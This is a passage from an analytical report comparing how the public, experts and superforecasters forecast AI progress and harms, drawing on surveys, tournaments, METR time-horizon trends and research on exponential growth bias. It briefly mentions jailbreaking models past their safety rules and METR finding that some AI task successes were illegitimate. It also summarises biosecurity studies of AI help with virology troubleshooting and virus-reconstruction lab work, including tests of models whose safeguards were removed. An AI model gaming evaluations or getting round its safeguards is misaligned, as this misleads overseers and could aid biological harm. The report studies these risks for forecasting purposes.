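According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the causes that forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Next came military systems that are autonomous or use AI, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI by humans. In the worry surveys, by contrast, both the public and national security practitioners put human misuse first. Part of the difference comes from the categories, because most cyberattacks are also human misuse. But infrastructure errors are a separate danger, since an AI system could mismanage a power grid without any criminal being involved and without pursuing ends of its own. Quinnipiac's September poll asked people whether human misuse or autonomous agents worried them more, so it had no obvious place for such an accident.

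### If progress is slow, and if it is rapid

The same wave included conditional questions about cybercrime and about a global catastrophe (over a tenth of humanity dying within five years). The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Experts' median forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
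| Losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts expected losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher if AI progressed rapidly. Many forecasters wrote that deception would drive the increase, as criminals use faked voices and video, choose targets automatically and tailor messages to each victim. Those who predicted high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

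Even the forecast for rapid AI progress has losses growing more slowly than they have in recent years. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert's figures imply growth of about 14% a year up to 2031 if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid, which would bring losses to $70 billion. If losses kept growing as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, close to the $93 billion that the median expert gave only a one-in-four chance of reaching if progress is rapid. It is reasonable to expect growth to slow, because banks and software companies respond to fraud and a large total is harder to double than a small one. The forecast covers only losses that victims report, so it could also be wrong if people become more or less willing to report them.

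The risk of catastrophe is much more sensitive to the pace of AI. The institute describes the difference between the rapid-progress and slow-progress worlds as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold, though the risk in the slow world is tiny. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid world, compared with about 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into taking protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

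Experts also thought rapid AI progress would raise the risk of authoritarianism. Without assuming any particular pace of progress, they expected China and Russia to remain the only authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the other eight would become authoritarian. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

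### More worry, slower progress, lower odds

The table below puts these forecasts beside what the groups feel about AI.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2024) | 51% | 15% | Not asked |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years (LEAP, spring 2026) | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
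| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks (LEAP, spring 2026) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 (LEAP, May–June 2026) | 35% | 62% | 70% |

The American public worries more about AI in general than AI experts do, although experts worry almost as much about hacking and criminal misuse. But the public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do, and its median probability of a major harm is little more than half of the experts'.

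These surveys do not show that a typical American holds all three views at once, because they asked different people different questions. For example, a person's worry that AI will eliminate jobs does not show what they think about events that kill 50 people. Pew and LEAP also recruited both the public and the experts in different ways, and Pew asked its questions in 2024, when AI was much less capable.

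LEAP asked the same panel for its forecasts and for its view of AI's effect on the country, so the two can be compared to a limited extent. The superforecasters were the most hopeful group and also gave the highest probability of a major harm, which suggests that people can expect a disaster and still think well of AI. The institute found the public less hopeful about several other effects as well. Only 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58.3% of experts, although similar shares of both expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. These group averages don't show which individuals hold which views, and people's views of AI's overall effect don't show how much they worry about security.

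A survey that asked the same people about both worry and probability could show whether the people who worry about AI are the ones who expect major harm. If five out of ten people are worried, the median estimate of the chance of a major harm is 35% whether the worried five all say 60% and the others 10%, or the reverse. In the first case, people worry because they expect a disaster, and a government that wants to understand public worry should look at the dangers people foresee. In the second, they are worried about something else, such as their jobs, and evidence about cyberattacks would probably not change how they feel.

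It would help even more to ask both groups for the chance of a major harm under slow and under rapid progress. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, and that everyone agrees that the chance is 30% if progress is slow and 80% if it is rapid. A person's overall probability is then

0.30 × (chance of slow progress) + 0.80 × (chance of rapid progress)

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance will arrive at a risk estimate of 35%, the public's median, while someone who gives it a 64% chance will arrive at 62%, the experts' median. They agree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of capability and disagree only about how capable it will become.

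The public may therefore give a lower probability of harm largely because it expects slower progress. The experts' answers support this, since they thought a catastrophe much less likely if progress is slow. But the two groups would have to expect very different rates of progress to explain the whole gap, and their views overlap heavily on most LEAP questions. The public may also expect less harm than experts do from equally capable AI systems. The institute's summary of the conditional forecasts gives only the experts' medians, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

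### A misreported forecast

When the institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the researchers had actually asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP's panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched what had happened.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability, as a blogger explains under the name titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Take a forecaster who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average expectation for the panel's vote is

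0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

and that is what she should answer, because the researchers scored this question by squared error. The reverse calculation is more troubling. If someone with the same opinion of the panel answers 23%, she must think that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. Yet a respondent who misread the question and simply gave her own probability would also have written 23% if that was what she believed. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misunderstood it. Nobody can tell from the published average how many others did.

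The institute corrected its paper and launch post to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also defended the design, because the researchers want questions they can score. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the panel's vote will be on record. The researchers also argued that the paper's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts both points but would have asked respondents for their own probability first, then added the question about the panel. That seems right, because the two answers would show what people believe about AI and how far they trust the panel to recognise rapid progress.

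The mistake matters for reading LEAP's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not for the forecasts of harm, cybercrime or eight-hour tasks, which do not depend on how the panel votes. The researchers defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the most likely midpoint if so. This is a real probability, but it combines what experts believe about AI with how they expect the panel to vote.

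### Starting points that may steer the answers

People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, argues that the survey's scenarios have this effect because even the "slow" one assumes great progress. In that scenario, household robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. A respondent who expects less has no scenario to choose, and may conclude that her own view is eccentric and raise her other forecasts.

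The objection is stronger for robots than for software. In a comment on titotal's article, the critic notes that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. But AI systems can already take over a simulated company network without help, so for hacking, a "slow" world in which AI is merely a capable assistant no longer looks too ambitious. The objection applies to the forecasts of cybercrime and catastrophe that ask people to imagine slow and rapid progress. It matters less for the probability of a major harm by 2050, which the institute reports without assuming a rate of progress.

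Recent figures can also act as anchors. When asking respondents to predict the share of working hours assisted by generative AI, the researchers told them that the current share was 2%. A later version of the study that produced this figure put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%. The median expert predicted 18% by 2030 and the median member of the public 10%. Everyone saw the same 2%, but people who know less about a subject have more reason to rely on a figure they are given, which might partly explain why the public expected slower growth. The researchers could test this by showing different starting figures to randomly chosen groups.

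Asking the same people repeatedly does not solve the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing, selection and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, and suggests that a repeated panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But a scenario that pushes everyone's answers upwards will probably do so every time, so changes in LEAP's forecasts may be more trustworthy than their level.

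### Who answers, and how far they disagree

Murphy and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate forecasters only among LEAP's public members, who are unusually engaged, so they learned nothing about people who would never join such a panel. Pew's random sample is better evidence about the wider public. It was also more doubtful than AI experts about self-driving cars, so LEAP's recruitment probably doesn't explain why the public expects slower progress. The 35% figure for a major harm has no comparable support from a random sample.

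Experts also choose whether to take part. The number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% between the second and the third. Those who stayed may be the people who find forecasting easiest or AI most important.

The experts also disagree widely with one another. On working hours, a quarter of them predicted 9% or less by 2030 and another quarter predicted more than 30%. The public's median of 10% was within the range of their predictions. The experts were also divided on what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI. The most optimistic quarter said at least 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter said 10% or less.

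Profession explains almost none of the disagreement among experts. When the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Company leaders differ more from the panel than any of these groups differ from one another. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The typical LEAP expert expects faster progress than the public does, but much slower progress than some of the people building the technology.

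## How the forecasts compared with events

Enough questions have resolved to judge each group's accuracy. On most measures of what AI can do, the public, AI experts and superforecasters underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it. Forecasts of what amateurs could do with AI in a laboratory, and of the disasters AI would cause, did not follow this pattern.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in the tournament's subjects, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts on 172 questions and had incentives to be accurate and to argue persuasively. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

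Four of those were about AI's results on difficult tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result that occurred | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
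| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on all four AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. This is partly because the superforecasters expected less change in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

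Expecting little change was generally a good strategy, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than extending the trend.

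A comparison sample of educated members of the public would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants for accuracy. That result covers all the resolved questions, not just those about AI, so it is weak evidence of how well the public forecasts AI.

Other contests had results similar to the tournament's on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews contests on AI test scores that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. Apparently, forecasters with a good record on elections and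 wars do not necessarily predict AI progress well.

### A virology test that AI passed years early

Maths scores are only loosely related to security. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk was more relevant. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study, for which researchers recruited 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and wet labs, where scientists handle living cells and chemicals.

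Each participant estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen hypothetical situations in which tests in early 2026 showed that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had a particular ability. In one situation, the models matched the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

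The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. For an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths in that year. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, and most of the experts expected the various abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare current models with virologists. OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, giving strong answers to long written questions about creating biological threats.

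This mistake is more troubling than a wrong forecast of a maths score. Most of the forecasters expected the test result in the 2030s, and they estimated that it would make a deadly epidemic in 2028 five times as likely.

They were more hopeful about safeguards. In another hypothetical situation, AI allowed half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With two sets of measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%:

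- AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download and alter them, and protect them against "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk. But no event has tested this forecast, and it assumes that countries adopt the screening rules and that the protections against jailbreaking work.

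### LEAP's forecasts and Todd's scorecard

LEAP's panel only started in June 2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines. But several of its forecasts for 2026 proved too low well before the year ended.

METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year (3 hours) and only slightly below the medians for experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours).

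AI companies had probably reached roughly the level the panel forecast for the end of the year before the survey began. According to Metavert, METR judged in its report on mid-February to mid-March that the companies' internal models likely had 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours, about twice that of the best public models. This gap alone will tend to make forecasters who see only released models predict advances too late.

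The experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts still underestimated progress, but GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems than those earlier models had solved between them, so it would be misleading to describe its score as five years' progress in a few weeks.

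In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd, who writes about AI and joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, includes his own mistakes. Some of his comparisons are below.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
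| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. "A little" understates the error at the upper end of that range, where events took three times as long as predicted.

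Other forecasters who expected very fast progress made the same kind of mistake. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to far surpassing people within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. But even this scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

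The biggest surprise was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved one of them in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, its median expert saw a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. The public and the superforecasters gave similar answers. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

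Some of the low LEAP forecasts may have reflected the prize's rules rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and many of the sceptics argued that this made the 2027 and 2030 dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Others argued that current systems could not produce the new concepts that such problems demand. The September solution, if it holds up, is evidence against this second argument, though the first group could still be right about the prize.

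### Too slow or too sure?

A forecaster can be badly wrong without being overconfident. Suppose she expects AI to score 40% on a test, with an 80% chance that the score will be between 10% and 90%, and it scores 85%. Her best guess was off by 45 points, but the result fell within her range. If her range had been 35% to 45%, the same result would suggest overconfidence but not prove it, because one in five of a well-calibrated person's 80% ranges should miss.

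Steinhardt's contests provide some evidence that forecasters were overconfident and that their median forecasts were too low. Results on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted, so they had considered scores that high very unlikely.

The 2022 tournament is harder to interpret. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so to be consistent they had to give all four AI results together a chance of 2.3% or less. All four occurred. One surprise of this size would be unremarkable among 38 questions. Four in the same direction look worse, but they may reflect a single mistake about AI, because AI systems that improve at one kind of reasoning usually improve at others.

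The best direct evidence on ranges comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyzes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Adding 80% ranges was optional, and between 111 and 149 people gave usable ones for each question.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
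| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

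About 77% of all these ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, so this group was not very overconfident overall. On three of the five AI tests, their ranges were if anything too wide.

The forecasters' ranges missed most often on revenue and, among the AI tests, on Cybench, which measures hacking ability. This one question can't show that people are especially overconfident about AI's cyber abilities, because all 130 people who gave ranges for it were predicting the same number. When that number came out unexpectedly high, many of them missed together. Even a well-calibrated group will have some questions on which far fewer than 80% of its ranges contain the result, and others on which nearly all do.

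Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise three of its ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same rise for models' ability to act on their own. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was 30%, and many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons.

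Most of these respondents came from the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, the organisation that ran the survey, and they were not typical of experts or the public. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from this. Even with such high expectations of AI, they underestimated its progress in hacking. LEAP's experts and the public might have done worse, but nobody asked them the same questions.

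### Which forecasts get a score

A forecast with a deadline can be proved too cautious sooner than it can be proved too optimistic. If someone predicts that AI will reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of December, a result in May can show that she was too cautious, but nothing can show that she was too optimistic until December is over. A list of forecasts already proved wrong will therefore contain mostly ones that were too cautious, even if the forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction.

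Todd was writing in October, and several of his examples concern the end of 2026, which weakens part of his case. His most optimistic forecast, that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by then, was still unresolved. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow, but five forecasts are too few to say whether his ranges were too narrow.

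The survey that Epoch AI analysed avoids this problem because all its forecasts were for the end of 2025. The median forecast was close on several AI tests and too high on one. But the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, so their accuracy does not contradict the evidence that other groups underestimated progress. The 2022 tournament also mostly avoids the problem, and its specialists and superforecasters clearly underestimated progress.

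Choosing different forecasts can reverse the verdict. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) collects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one came true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Bold predictions from famous people attract attention because they are extreme, so most can be expected to fail, and they are a poor sample of what experts believe.

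### Good scores and practical help

Many of the forecasts that proved too low were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Test scores can exaggerate what AI can do in practice. For example, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on its tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's research tasks have quick, clear feedback, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code.

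Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a laboratory trial that shows how much this can matter for security. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to do the kinds of work involved in reconstructing a virus. The three main tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. All the novices could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards.

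In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
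| *Result* | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI. The superforecasters were the most accurate, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate. However, the groups were too small for these differences to be statistically reliable.

If the two groups were about the same size, only about five novices succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But if the median forecast had been right, about 20 of those with AI would have succeeded, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, so the trial is better evidence of how accurate the forecasters were than of how much AI can help a novice now.

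In biology, forecasters made opposite mistakes at around the same time. They underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a troubleshooting test, and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work in a trial. Someone who looked at only one of these results would think the experts either complacent or alarmist.

The two studies also raise doubt about how much the earlier experts would change their forecasts on learning that AI had passed the virology test. They had said that this would raise the risk of a deadly epidemic in 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after o3 had matched the top team, and the median estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. These forecasters were different people answering a slightly broader question, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but a fivefold increase should still have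 been visible. Perhaps many of them had not heard about the test, or perhaps people react more strongly to an imagined result than to a real one. After Parry and colleagues told them the laboratory trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%.

Benchmarks only partly explain the forecasts that were too low. AI revenue and AI's share of work also grew faster than most forecasters expected, and both depend on people finding AI useful enough to pay for or use at work. Neither measures whether AI can help someone carry out an attack.

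### Disasters that did not happen

In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether, before 2025, people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country. The community gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

The forecasters deserve only a little credit for this. When a disaster does not happen, a 1% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 10% forecast earns 0.01, both of which are excellent. The absence of a disaster barely helps to decide between the two forecasts, because it was only 1.1 times as likely if the true chance was 1% as if it was 10%. It is strong evidence only against forecasts that a disaster was nearly certain. Metaculus users have since given higher probabilities to events further ahead, including an 80% chance that an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do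 at least $1 billion in damage before 2032.

Participants in the 2022 tournament who did well on the 38 short-run questions were about as worried about disasters by 2100 as those who did badly, with correlations close to zero for each kind of risk. The tournament therefore offers little support for trusting someone's view of such risks because of a good record on resolved questions. Likewise, the superforecasters' poor record on AI tests is not a reason to raise or lower their estimate of a 70% chance of major AI-driven harm by 2050. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

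## How people extend a trend and revise an expectation

Many of the AI forecasts that proved too low were about quantities that multiply over time, such as time horizons and AI companies' revenue. To forecast these well, people have to project the growth and adjust the projection as new results come in. Experiments in other fields show that people project this kind of growth badly. There is much less evidence about how well they adjust their projections.

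### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each period, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. People who judge such growth by intuition tend to treat it as closer to a straight line than it is. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, call this mistake exponential growth bias.

The classic experiment dates from 1975. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. If the true series multiplied by e^b at each step, people continued it as if it multiplied by

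α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2, according to Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would continue the series as if it grew by about 15% a step. After five steps the quantity would be 32 times its starting size, and the person would expect it to be twice its starting size.

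Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more of the series did not help them extend it. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), they report that people made much smaller errors when the series was falling rather than rising.

Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. Interviewers had asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought something for $1,000 and paid in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies an annual rate of about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Someone who overlooks this might answer 20%. More biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. They also used financial advice more and benefited more from it.

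People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers et al., 2020) describes a March 2020 study in which people estimated the number of coronavirus cases for each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46%.

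*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticises the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the pandemic. But the evidence for the bias no longer depends on that experiment. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found the bias even in a highly educated sample whose members knew about it, so AI experts are probably not immune.

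### From 1.5 hours to eight

LEAP's question about eight-hour software tasks shows how much the method of projection matters. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, its length after time t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the starting value and d is the doubling time. Going from 1.5 hours to eight means multiplying by 5.3, which takes 2.4 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that is about 10 months.

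Now suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through the last doubling. The horizon rose by 0.75 hours in four months, so she adds 0.75 hours every four months and reaches eight hours after about 35 months. If she instead draws the line through the whole previous year, it takes about five years to reach eight hours, because at the same doubling time the horizon would have been 11 minutes a year earlier.

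Four months is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time, but estimates vary with the starting date. METR (2026) published these estimates in January for the 50% horizon, and reports elsewhere that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time from 1.5 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 times | 16 months |
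| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times | 10 months |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 times | 7 months |

The 131-day estimate is close to the AI Security Institute's 4.7 months for hacking tasks, and it fits what happened in 2025. On METR's current tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, had a 50% horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes on METR's earlier set of tasks). The horizon therefore grew in nine months by the same multiple as an increase from 1.5 hours to eight.

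ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every model equally changes the level of the trend but not how fast it rises.

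More recent doubling times are hard to find because METR's estimates have a 16-hour limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027. A straight line through the last doubling would reach eight hours in spring 2029. LEAP's median expert and median member of the public expected even slower growth, with the horizon reaching eight hours in 2030 and 2037 respectively.

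The experts' date is about what the 1975 experiment would predict. A β of 0.2 makes the doubling time five times as long, or 20 months, so 2.4 doublings take four years, which gives 2030. A β of about 0.07, also in the range the experimenters found, would give the public's date. But these matches are weak evidence that growth bias produced the forecasts. LEAP's respondents had background information and plenty of time to calculate, and someone who calculated correctly but expected progress to slow could give the same year.

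An out-of-date starting value can distort a forecast as much as a wrong growth rate. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview alone accounted for one of the 2.4 doublings. Someone whose picture of AI is a year old starts about three doublings too low, so her forecast will be a year late even if she projects the growth perfectly.

### Why low scores hide progress

Test scores can mislead even people who understand exponential growth, because a score cannot pass 100%. A more useful measure is often the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose an AI system starts with a score of 2% and its odds double every period.

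| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% |
| Gain in points | | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

The system improves at a constant rate, but the early gains look negligible. Someone who saw the score rise from 4% to 8% and assumed it would keep rising by four points per period would expect 24% in period 6, but the actual score is 57%. Near the top of the scale, the same steady improvement looks like a slowdown.

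METR's curve for time horizons implies this pattern. In its simplest version, with b equal to 1, the odds of success on a task equal the time horizon divided by the length of the task, so every doubling of the horizon doubles the odds on every task. A task 49 times as long as the horizon has a 2% chance of success. If the horizon doubles every four months, that chance stays below 15% for the first year and reaches 57% after two years. At that rate, a security team that saw AI succeed at 4% of difficult break-ins and expected the danger to be several years away could see it succeed at more than half of them 20 months later.

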